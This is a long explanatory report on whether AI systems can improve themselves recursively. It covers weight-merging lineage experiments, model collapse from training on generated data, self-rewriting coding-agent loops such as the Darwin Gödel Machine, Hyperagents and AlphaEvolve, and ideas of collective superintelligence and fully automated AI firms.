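Gilestro started with single merges. He trained three specialists from one base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. Each specialist was an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the base model's weights stay fixed. A verifier marked every answer right or wrong.

On easy puzzles, the merged model solved more new problems than the best specialist. With a base model of 0.5 billion parameters, it solved 65% compared with the specialist's 59%. With 7 billion parameters, it solved 87% compared with 81%. Unlike every specialist, the merged model had no very weak subject.

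On harder puzzles, averaging the 7-billion-parameter specialists scored 41%, the same as the best specialist, while routing each question to the right specialist scored 50%. With a different base model of 1.7 billion parameters, routing scored 33% and averaging scored 17%, less than the best specialist.

Averaging three specialists leaves each one's changes at a third of their strength. This does little harm if the base model can almost solve the problems by itself, but on hard problems the specialist's training makes more of a difference. Gilestro therefore expects routing to have the largest advantage where the averaged model solves far fewer problems than the specialists could between them.

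Selection can recover some of the loss. Gilestro made many merges with different proportions of each parent and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. On hard tasks, the selected merge beat a merge with fixed proportions in every run, including one in which the fixed merge failed badly.

### The six-generation experiment

The main experiment followed three lineages that started from the same base model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Each generation had three steps:

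1. Each lineage continued training its parent's adapter on one new skill, with 300 examples of that skill and 150 examples of skills it had learned earlier.
2. Depending on the rule being tested, the lineage might average its adapter with another one. It tried three mixing ratios and used the best.
3. A verifier tested the result on 60 new questions for each of six skills. The result then became the next parent.

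The skills included answering science questions, finding answers in a text and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each lineage learned the six skills in a different order. At first, a lineage had none of its partner's skills, but by the sixth generation it already had all of them.

| Rule | Final accuracy on all six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 79% |
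| Merge for the first two generations, then stop | 79% |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 27% |
| Teach one model all six skills, without a population | 80% |

For three generations, lineages that had to merge kept up with those that never merged, but then their accuracy fell from 65% to 27%. It was even lower, at 24%, on the skills they had already studied. Merging with an ancestor did much less damage, but accuracy was still 14 percentage points lower than in lineages that never merged.

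Optional merging helped at first, scoring 68% against 60% for lineages that never merged. The unmerged lineages later caught up, and the final scores were 79.2% and 79.6%, a difference of one or two questions out of 360. The optional rule rejected 44% of proposed merges in the first generation and all of them in the last. Stopping merges after two generations worked just as well, so the rule's advantage came from when it stopped merging, not from choosing good partners.

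Gilestro then added selection by replacing the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest-scoring one after every generation. This raised the average score early on, but the final scores were 80.4% without merging and 79.3% with optional merging. Merging's early lead had again disappeared by the fifth generation.

Recombination therefore made the lineages learn faster but did not raise their final performance. Taken alone, this is evidence against the fourth premise, but merging had little chance to do so in this experiment. Every lineage was eventually trained on all six skills, so it could acquire them without a partner. Gilestro attributes the limit of about 80% to the capacity of a single adapter. All the adapters were the same size. A larger adapter, or more than 300 examples per skill, might have raised the limit with or without merging.

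The models were also small, and selection had only three lineages to choose from. A better test would let many lineages make different discoveries and then check whether merging could combine them. Faster learning could also matter more if the models helped design their successors, which these did not.

### Conflicting answers and distance between weights

For questions with two possible answers, one of the six skills required "yes" or "no" and another required "1" or "2". A model cannot answer the same question in both formats, so if its parents disagree, it has to disagree with at least one of them. If two parents disagree on 40% of the questions they share, the merged model's rates of disagreement with them on those shared questions must add up to at least 40%.

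Gilestro tested whether such conflicts harm merging more than distance between the parents' weights does, starting with small image classifiers. Two networks trained on the same task from different random starting points merged almost perfectly once software had matched their units. When he taught two networks different labels for the same images, matching the units made almost no difference. As the share of conflicting labels rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%.

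Distance between the networks did not by itself harm the merged model. In another test, Gilestro trained two networks on different classes of images for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each forgot the classes that only the other had been trained on and scored about 50%, but the network made by averaging them scored 95.5%.

Language models gave similar results. Gilestro taught pairs of specialists opposite ways to respond to "sort this list", which does not specify a direction. Each parent scored 23–25% by its own convention, but the merged models scored 2%, 12% and 16% in three runs. When specialists in unrelated tasks were trained for twelve passes through the data instead of one, the merged model's score on those tasks rose from 76% to 95%.

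Conflict between skills does not fully explain the collapse in the six-generation experiment, though. Gilestro repeated the experiment with the two conflicting skills either first or last. With the conflict first, compulsory merging caused an early dip, a recovery by the third generation and a collapse from the fifth. With the conflict last, the collapse began in the fourth generation, before the conflicting skills were introduced.

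Gilestro concludes that conflict determines how much damage each merge does, but that something else, which grows with each generation, determines when the lineages can no longer recover. It could be either the total amount of training an adapter has had or the number of skills it holds, because the two increased together in every version of the experiment. This is a more serious problem for a breeding loop than conflicting formats, because developers could agree on a format, but the lineages with the late conflict collapsed while they were merging only compatible skills.

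### Predicting which merges will fail

A loop would waste less computation if developers could identify bad pairs before merging them. Gilestro tried six predictors on 39 pairs of specialists. One of the best was simply how often the two parents disagreed when asked the same questions. Its rank correlation with the damage from merging was 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The distance between the parents' weight changes had no detectable relationship with the damage.

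An early result had suggested the opposite, because similarity between the parents' weight changes had a correlation of 0.60 with the damage and looked like the best predictor. The correlation fell to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that shared training data without conflicting, because the measure had mostly been detecting shared data.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, also found that conflicts between weights were a poor predictor of which merges would fail, and that differences in how the parents represented inputs internally were a much better one. The team merged specialists eight at a time. In about two-thirds of 25 randomly chosen groups, the merged model lost more than 30% of the specialist's performance on at least one task. The choice of tasks mattered far more than the merging method.

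In one of their results, averaging reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, from 84.5% to 12.7%. WNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The much lower score suggests a conflict between answer conventions, with the merged model reversing its answers or using another task's format, although the study did not test this explanation.

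The test format can also hide the effects of a merge. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) measured interference, which is how far a merged model's predictions differ from those expected by adding its parents' separate effects. On plain coding prompts, a merge of coding and safety specialists showed 6.9 percentage points more interference than a merge of coding and maths specialists. The gap shrank to 0.3 points with the same prompts in the instruction format used for training, but was 12.5 points in a chat format the specialists had not been trained on.

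However, merges may fail for reasons other than interference. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, removed the interference inside merged models that had collapsed, and their performance did not recover. The damage came from the changes each parent contributed separately. Measures of the models' internal states ranked merging methods correctly, which agrees with the result from Cao and colleagues.

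### Losing rare abilities through training data

Models can also inherit from one another through data, when developers train a new model on text that an earlier one generated. Repeating this for many generations can lead to model collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that researchers have defined this term in at least eight ways, and uses it to mean the irreversible loss of rare content.

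Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, demonstrated this with a language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. The first generation learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later generation learned from the same amount of text written by its predecessor. After twelve generations, the training text contained 20% as many different rare words as at the start. Replacing 10% of each generation's training text with fresh passages from the book raised this to 49%, and replacing half raised it to 86%. Keeping all the earlier training texts prevented the loss entirely.

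Chance is enough to explain the result. If a word makes up one in 30,000 words of a text, a random sample of 30,000 words has about a 37% chance of missing it. Once the word has disappeared, later generations cannot learn it from their predecessors. Le's calculation based on such chance losses predicted the share of rare words to within three percentage points in every generation.

Neural networks do not copy exactly, so they can lose variety faster or slower than this. In one of Gilestro's experiments, an image generator learned to draw 30 kinds of handwritten digit. After fifteen generations, each trained on the previous one's drawings, the generator drew only one kind. Adding about 10% real digits in each generation preserved all 30.

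Gilestro derived a formula for how much variety survives in the long run if copying is exact. He measures diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen examples are of different kinds. If each generation learns from n examples produced by its predecessor and m real ones, the share of the original diversity that remains is

diversity kept = m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

When m is much smaller than n, this is approximately 2m / (2m + 1), so it depends on the number of real examples rather than their share of the training data.

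| Real examples per generation | Diversity kept with 200 inherited examples | Diversity kept with 2 million inherited examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Ten real examples make up about 5% of the smaller training set but only 0.0005% of the larger one. The formula gives the level diversity eventually reaches, but a large training set takes a very long time to get there. Without any real data, diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. After 100 generations, about 61% would remain with 200 examples, but more than 99.99% with 2 million. Ten real examples would therefore make almost no difference to the diversity of a large training set over only tens of generations.

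A lineage can also lose rare abilities while its measured diversity stays high, because common abilities dominate the measure. In Le's experiment with 10% fresh text, each generation received about 3,000 real words. By Gilestro's formula, the lineage should keep 99.98% of its diversity, yet it lost half of its rare words. *Context Collapse* (2026) likewise notes that average performance can appear stable while rare patterns disappear. A fitness test that measures only average performance could miss this loss.

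For one rare ability, a different formula applies. If the ability appears in a fraction p of real examples, the chance that at least one of m real examples contains it is

1 − e^(−mp)

If an ability appears in one of every 10,000 examples, ten real examples have a 0.1% chance of including it, and 10,000 have a 63% chance. A developer who knows which abilities are at risk can protect them with fewer examples by choosing relevant ones. In a simulation with ten topics, Gilestro preserved about half of one topic's rare items by drawing all the real examples from that topic, compared with 7% when the same number of examples was spread across all ten.

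Selection can make the losses worse. Le trained OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, on the half of its predecessor's text to which the predecessor had assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, only 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Gilestro simulated a related problem by scoring agents on how well they agreed with one another, and the population settled confidently on a poor solution. That scoring rule was bound to reward agreement over quality, but a loop without a verifier could have the same problem.

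Knowledge can also accumulate from one generation to the next. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each of them a city, and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived. In every generation, 30% of the text was fresh and the previous model generated the rest. Models that restarted from the original pretrained weights each generation gave the correct city for 19% of the people, compared with 65% for models that continued from their predecessor's weights. Training on entirely fresh text reached 55%.

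Inherited weights also preserve mistakes. When 40% of the people moved between generations, the lineage that inherited its weights correctly named only 28% of the current cities and gave an outdated answer for 21% of people. When Le trained the models on scientific abstracts, inheritance also performed worse than restarting and made the models less accurate at predicting rare words.

### Populations that grow alike

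Repeated merging can stop improving models long before it makes them worse. In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) started with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, merged the best models in pairs, and added the merged models to the population. They measured the average score on tests of maths, common sense and truthfulness.

The best original model scored 66.28. The best merge scored 66.84 in the first generation and 68.72 in the second, and further generations brought no improvement. By then, the best models had become very similar. The correlations between their weight changes were often above 0.9, so merging two of them produced almost the same model again.

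The researchers then paired the best model with its least similar partner. This let the population improve to 69.13 by the fifth generation, only 0.41 points above the earlier plateau. They used the same three tests to choose models and measure the results, so even some of this small gain may be luck. Two lines of descent in the family tree of one publicly shared merge also improved rapidly and then plateaued. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not support sustained evolution".

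Abrantes and colleagues saw the same pattern when they evolved small image classifiers from random weights. A standard evolutionary algorithm improved faster at first when it combined models, but it settled on a worse solution than it did without recombination. Combining models made them more alike, and nothing restored the differences. M2N2, which scores models higher for solving problems that others miss, kept improving for longer. With a larger archive, progress was slower at first but the final result was better.

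In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, two rival merging methods stopped improving after about five search steps. EvoGM got past this plateau by replacing the parent models with its best merges between rounds, and its results kept improving as the number of rounds increased from one to five.

However, those replacements could not add anything that the ten original parents lacked. A merge of EvoGM's merges is still the base model plus a weighted sum of those parents' task vectors, no matter how many generations are run.

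New models can provide the missing variation. In continual merging, developers add specialists to one merged model as they become available. *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation* (2026) requires each step to use only the current merged model and the new one, not the earlier specialists or their data. Under this restriction, simple averaging dilutes old skills. If each new model makes up half of the average, the first model's share falls to one sixteenth after four merges. *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging* (2026) reports that simple methods often lose earlier skills because the changes to the weights interfere with one another.

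Better merging methods preserve more of a model's earlier skills. *BACAM* (2026) describes a method for merging AI agents one after another and tests it on a sequence of five tasks, including online shopping and web search. Adding the fifth agent, a specialist in airline customer service, lowered scores on the earlier tasks by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The merged agent completed 41% of the airline tasks, while the specialist alone completed 48%.

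## Agents that rewrite their own code and keep the best versions

An agent's scaffold is easier to select and recombine than a network's weights because it is ordinary code, so a developer can read each change, undo it or copy it into another agent. An agent that writes software can also edit its own scaffold, and since 2025 several groups have built loops in which agents rewrite their scaffolds over many generations.

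### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their loop starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then runs for 80 rounds:

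1. Pick a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance and having many children lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. Turn the logs of the parent's tests into a proposal for one new feature. The parent then writes this feature into its own code.
3. Test the child on ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on more. The most promising agents get the longest tests.
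4. Store the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Every child has one parent, so the loop uses selection without recombination.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best open-source agent that people had designed.

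Many of the changes were the kind a human engineer might make. The original editing tool could only display or replace whole files, so the agents wrote one that could show a few lines or replace a single passage. They also began attempting each task several times and having a language model choose the best attempt, a method called best-of-n sampling. Part of the gain therefore came from spending more computation on each task.

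Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full loop | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the loop made almost no progress because one bad edit weakened every later agent. The archive also let the loop build on agents that scored lower than their parents. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two of these, from rounds 4 and 56, which a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded.

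The version in which the starting agent makes every change helps test the stronger form of the fourth premise, that improved systems get better at improving. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full loop, and its progress soon tapered off. Only 33% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51% in the full loop. These results are evidence that improved agents are better at improving, though the difference on Polyglot is only five tasks. The full loop's result is at least repeatable, since three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

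### The ceiling set by a frozen model

The 80 rounds never changed the language model itself. A scaffold can give a model better tools, more attempts and notes from earlier work, but the same network still makes every decision. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an inherent limit of their system.

Their tests with other models suggest that an agent's score depends heavily on the underlying model. They had evolved the SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they switched it to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose by almost ten points to 59.5% without further evolution. The starting agent scored only 19% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the high score also depended on the evolved scaffold.

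On Polyglot, the agents had solved their tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of evolution had produced. With the evolved scaffold, Claude scored only 33.3%. Most of the changes evolution had found on Polyglot apparently helped o3-mini but did little for Claude.

A scaffold also has to compete with simply trying again. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave each method a budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a computer's command line. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) They averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

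- Without a verifier, a single attempt with the original scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks. Five attempts, from which the model chose its favourite, solved 72.3%, and the evolved scaffold solved 67.4%.
- With a verifier, five attempts solved 82.0%. One attempt with the evolved scaffold solved 69.7%, about two points more than one attempt with the original.

This comparison slightly understates the benefit of evolution. A developer can evolve a scaffold once and then use it on any number of tasks, while repeated sampling needs five attempts every time and works best with a verifier, which most real tasks lack. Five rounds is also far fewer than 80.

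The result reversed in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, whose games have unfamiliar rules, adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80% on the same budget. On another set of games, the advantage was 11%. This is probably because the scaffold can store what the agent learns about a new game, which the frozen network cannot otherwise retain. Adapting the scaffold can therefore add the least where the model already knows the subject, and more where a few written rules can fill a gap in its knowledge.

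Gains have also become smaller as starting agents have improved. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four evolution methods on GPT-5.4, with two well-engineered starting scaffolds and two benchmarks, one for banking tasks and one for coding. The sixteen final agents scored between 2.2 points lower and 6.6 points higher than they had at the start. Eleven improved, although a two-point change is within the noise. Each run cost between about $720 and $2,370, and eight of the eleven improved agents were more expensive to use than their starting agents.

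All sixteen agents lost some abilities while gaining others. In one banking run, the final agent solved 13 tasks that its ancestor had failed on all eight attempts, but it failed all eight attempts on 10 tasks that its ancestor had sometimes solved. Some of these changes are due to luck, since an agent that solves a task on one attempt in eight can easily fail it eight times in a row. The average score rose by 5.2 points, so it did not show the losses.

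The same experiments showed epistasis in scaffolds. The researchers took two groups of changes from each of eight final agents and added each group separately to the starting agent. In six cases, the complete agent beat both partial versions. In one of these, the starting agent scored 69.9%, either group alone lowered the score to 69.1% or less, and the complete agent scored 72.6%. In the other two cases, one group alone beat the complete agent. Copying a useful change from one agent to another can therefore fail even when the code is readable.

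### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that a better coder is better at improving code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing the score used to choose parents with the best score among each agent's descendants in finished runs. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for a similar system called SICA. Mediocre agents could produce strong descendants, and high-scoring agents often failed to.

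Their remedy is to score whole lines of descent. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade score is the share of tests passed by everyone in its clade:

clade score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants / tests they took

Suppose agent A passes six tests out of ten and its two children pass four and three. Agent B passes only five, but its children pass six and seven. A's own score is higher, but its clade score is 13/30, or 43%, compared with 18/30, or 60%, for B. The loop would usually give B another child.

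The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the results of its descendants, much as dairy farmers judge a bull by its daughters' milk. New agents have no descendants yet, so the method also has to give them a chance. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range made plausible by the results of the agent and its descendants. The agent with the highest draw then produces a modified version of itself. An agent with few test results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw.

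The system also separates making agents from testing them. At each step it either creates a child or gives an existing agent one more task, so an agent that keeps failing stops using up the budget. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests there are about 55 agents, averaging roughly 15 tests each.

On the SWE-bench tasks, the clade score had a correlation of 0.778 with the success of later descendants when agents with more test results were given more weight. With equal weights, its lead was much smaller: the correlation was 0.512, compared with 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA. On Polyglot, the clade score was clearly ahead with either weighting.

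Choosing parents better improved the final agent modestly and greatly reduced computing time. After 800 tests on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 and SICA's solved 30. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it ran tests and edits in parallel.

In a longer run with GPT-5 mini, the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4% over 8,000 tests. On problems the loop had never used, the final agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. The network's weights stayed fixed here too. The University of Cambridge's *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that also chooses agents by their clades.

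How well an agent's own score predicts its children's improvement seems to depend on the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues took four final agents at a time, had each produce three children, and checked which parent's children improved most. On coding tasks, the usual score-based rules would have picked the best parent more than 55% of the time. On banking tasks, they would have picked it 18% of the time with one scaffold and 9% with the other, compared with 25% expected from choosing at random. These figures are rough because each parent had only three children. The difference may arise because editing a scaffold is a coding task, so skill at coding predicts skill at editing much better than skill at banking does.

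### Changing the procedure for making changes

*Hyperagents* tries to address a mismatch in the Darwin Gödel Machine between an agent's skill at its task and its skill at modifying itself. An agent that improved at writing poetry, for example, would get no better at modifying itself. The agents also cannot edit the human-written procedure that turns test logs into proposed changes.

A hyperagent combines two agents in one program. The task agent performs tasks, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. People still decide which parents the loop picks and how it tests their children, and the language model stays frozen.

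The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and writing the reward functions used to train a simulated robot. Accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for an agent designed by people. The robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero on both tasks. After the researchers adapted its fixed procedure by hand, it reached 59% and 0.348, and the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant. The editable procedure thus roughly replaced the work of adapting the system to each subject by hand.

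Some meta agents added tools for tracking their own progress. One wrote a program that recorded every generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising. Another feature stored written conclusions. According to one entry, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but too harshly, generation 64 was better balanced, and a later version should combine the two. No one had programmed the system to recombine agents in this way.

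### Measuring the ability to improve

A higher task score does not show that the meta agent has improved, so the researchers measured it separately. Their measure, improvement@50 or imp@50, works like this:

1. Freeze a meta agent, so that it can no longer change itself.
2. Give it a task agent and let it produce 50 new ones, building on its own earlier results.
3. Choose the best on one set of questions and score it on another.
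4. Subtract the score of the original task agent.

They applied it to grading solutions to olympiad-level maths problems, a task none of the agents had worked on. The agents came from the earlier runs on paper review and robots. The table gives the median of five runs.

| Taken from the earlier runs | imp@50 in maths grading |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
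| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the transferred skill was mainly in improving agents. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on the same test.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the original task agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. An agent that guessed grades in the right format would have beaten it. Part of the 0.63 therefore comes from fixing the format, a simple repair that the untrained meta agent failed to make in 50 attempts.

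The result was weaker in a longer test, in which the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that chance could explain. Experience helped early on but gave little or no lasting advantage, much like merging in Gilestro's six-generation experiment. The loop also improved a human-designed maths grader, but only from 56.1% to 60.1% accuracy on the full benchmark.

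For improvement to accelerate, imp@50 would have to keep rising as each generation of meta agents built the next. The experiment covers only one such step, comparing untrained meta agents with experienced ones. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that evolves programs instead of agents. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test. A fast version of Google's Gemini model proposes many changes, and a stronger version proposes better ones. The system runs and scores each new program, stores it in a database, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide which stored programs to show the models next.

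Google has used several of AlphaEvolve's results in its own operations. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of Gemini's kernels, a small program for multiplying matrices, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's proposals, so the system slightly sped up the training of its own successor.

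A 23% faster kernel needs about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving means the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time. Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would save only that 5%.

If every cycle of improvement cut training time by 1%, the number of cycles n needed to halve it would follow from

0.99ⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69

That would take about ten weeks if a cycle lasted a day, almost six years if it lasted a month, and 69 years if it lasted a year. The feedback would shorten this a little. If cycles consisted entirely of training, each would be 1% shorter than the one before, and all 69 would take as long as 50 cycles of the original length.

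One such saving is also small compared with ordinary progress. Genewein and colleagues' estimate of the yearly gain from better algorithms implies that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by 1% about every three days.

AlphaEvolve has since spread to more uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, a collection of results from May 2026, reports that engineers now regularly use the system to design the company's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache, a task that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, which is equivalent to 69 successive 1% savings in training time. The gain was probably this large because Klarna's code had more room for improvement than Gemini's. The collection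 gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. In the 2025 tests on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of similar open systems, each 100 steps long. The best program in a run was typically only four to six generations from the starting program, because most steps went into branches that died out. Many runs improved sharply once and then plateaued. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

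The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure, made it more efficient or added an outside library were more likely to raise the score, but the models tried them less often. A hundred steps therefore produced far fewer than a hundred generations of progress, as in the AIDE² run.

### Three meanings of recursive improvement

People call all these systems recursive, but they use the word for three different achievements. A loop may produce a better product, meaning an agent or program that does its task better. It may produce a better improver, which makes more useful changes than its predecessor. Or it may produce a better base model, which raises the limit on what systems built on it can do.

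| System | Better product | Better improver | Better base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | Yes | Tested, but inconclusive | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes, in coding | No |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Yes | Not measured separately | No |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes, including in a new subject | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | Not shown | No, but training became 1% faster |

A better product speeds up the loop only if it also helps make the next one. AlphaEvolve's improved job scheduler saves Google money but doesn't help find new programs. Improving the improver does speed up the loop, but in these systems the improver still relies on a frozen language model, so the gains should shrink as the agents get closer to using everything the model can do.

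The quality of the base model also limits how good an improver can be. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) asked agents to build other agents for maths, science and programming. Only five of 39 configurations beat the human-built agents, and four of those used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet or Opus models. No open-weight model matched the human-built agents in any reasoning subject.

A loop that improved its own base model could raise this ceiling, but each generation would take much longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to run 80 rounds, or one new agent every four hours. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its own model. They left this for later work because each candidate would need a training run, which takes far more computation than testing a new scaffold.

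## Many systems working together without being merged

A developer with many useful agents can keep them separate rather than combine them into one. The agents can divide up the work and check one another's results, as people do in a company. Such a group could achieve far more than any single agent in it, even if no agent's weights or scaffold changed.

### Collective superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, another of the study notes on Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects, and *Collective superintelligence* defines it as one whose overall performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general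 domains.

Superintelligence is a high bar for a collective system, because the current systems it must outperform include human organisations. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence, but notes that Bostrom reserves the term "superintelligence" for something much more powerful.

A large group and a single more capable mind can do different things. If a job consists of 1,000 independent parts that take a day each, 1,000 agents can finish it in a day. But if one part requires an insight that no member can reach, the whole group may fail, just as a thousand chimpanzees are no closer to proving a theorem than one is. People often get around this by breaking a hard problem into easier steps, but not every problem can be broken up.

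Work that has to happen in sequence also limits a group. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computing:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

Here f is the share of the work that n agents can divide among themselves. If f is 90%, a thousand agents finish about 9.9 times as fast as one, and the speedup stays below 10 times however many agents are added. A larger group may still be useful for solving a larger problem in the same time.

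Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a large enough group of human-level researchers might design a mind that can do things they cannot.

### Patel's argument about AI firms

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that even people who expect human-level AI soon underestimate what companies staffed entirely by AIs could do. He thinks the AIs' main advantages come from being digital and have "nothing to do with raw IQ". He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

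| Advantage | Patel's example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A million copies of Google's best engineers | Spreads existing ability |
| Merging | A central AI absorbs what all its copies have learned | Transfers knowledge |
| Distillation | Specialised copies know every component of a data centre | Transfers knowledge |
| Scaling | An AI chief executive uses $100 billion of computing a year | Buys more thought per decision |
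| Evolution | Successful firms copy themselves | Could raise ability through selection |

Copying raises the average worker only to the level of the best one. Merging and distillation save the years people spend learning what others already know. Better-informed workers may then make new discoveries, and Patel expects a population of millions to make many more discoveries. But the essay assumes that knowledge passes between AIs without loss. Current methods are far from this, and repeated merging destroyed most of the skills in Gilestro's lineages.

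Only the evolution of firms resembles a breeding loop. Patel takes the idea from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the most successful corporations don't clone themselves and take over every industry. Branwen answered that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. An AI firm could copy its entire staff, but it would still need a fitness test. Patel suggests using profits and losses, which he describes as slower than internal planning but unbiased. If it takes a year of trading to show which firm is better, each generation lasts about a year, however quickly the firms can copy themselves.

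### Passing on what a group has learned

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher answers many questions, and training adjusts the student's weights until it tends to give similar answers. A student that learns from text alone can have a different base model or internal structure from its teacher, whereas weight merging usually requires models to share both.

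A developer could distil a whole group in four steps:

1. Have all the agents attempt a large set of problems.
2. Use a verifier to mark their solutions.
3. Keep the correct solutions, whichever agent found them.
4. Train a new model on those solutions.

In the earlier example, a hundred agents solve 80 of 100 problems between them, and the best one solves 60. The student is trained on correct solutions to all 80, so it may learn to solve all those kinds of problem by itself. It gets no solutions to the other 20, and can solve them only by generalising from the 80. Distillation can therefore produce a single model with the group's combined ability, which can serve as a parent for the next generation. Training on the agents' averaged outputs would lose this advantage, as in Gilestro's experiments.

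Patel imagines a continuous version, in which a central AI keeps creating specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn.

### Superorganisms

Workers also have their own interests, which can make large groups hard to manage. In 2010 Shulman argued that copies of a single emulated mind could largely avoid this problem. He called such a group a superorganism if its members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

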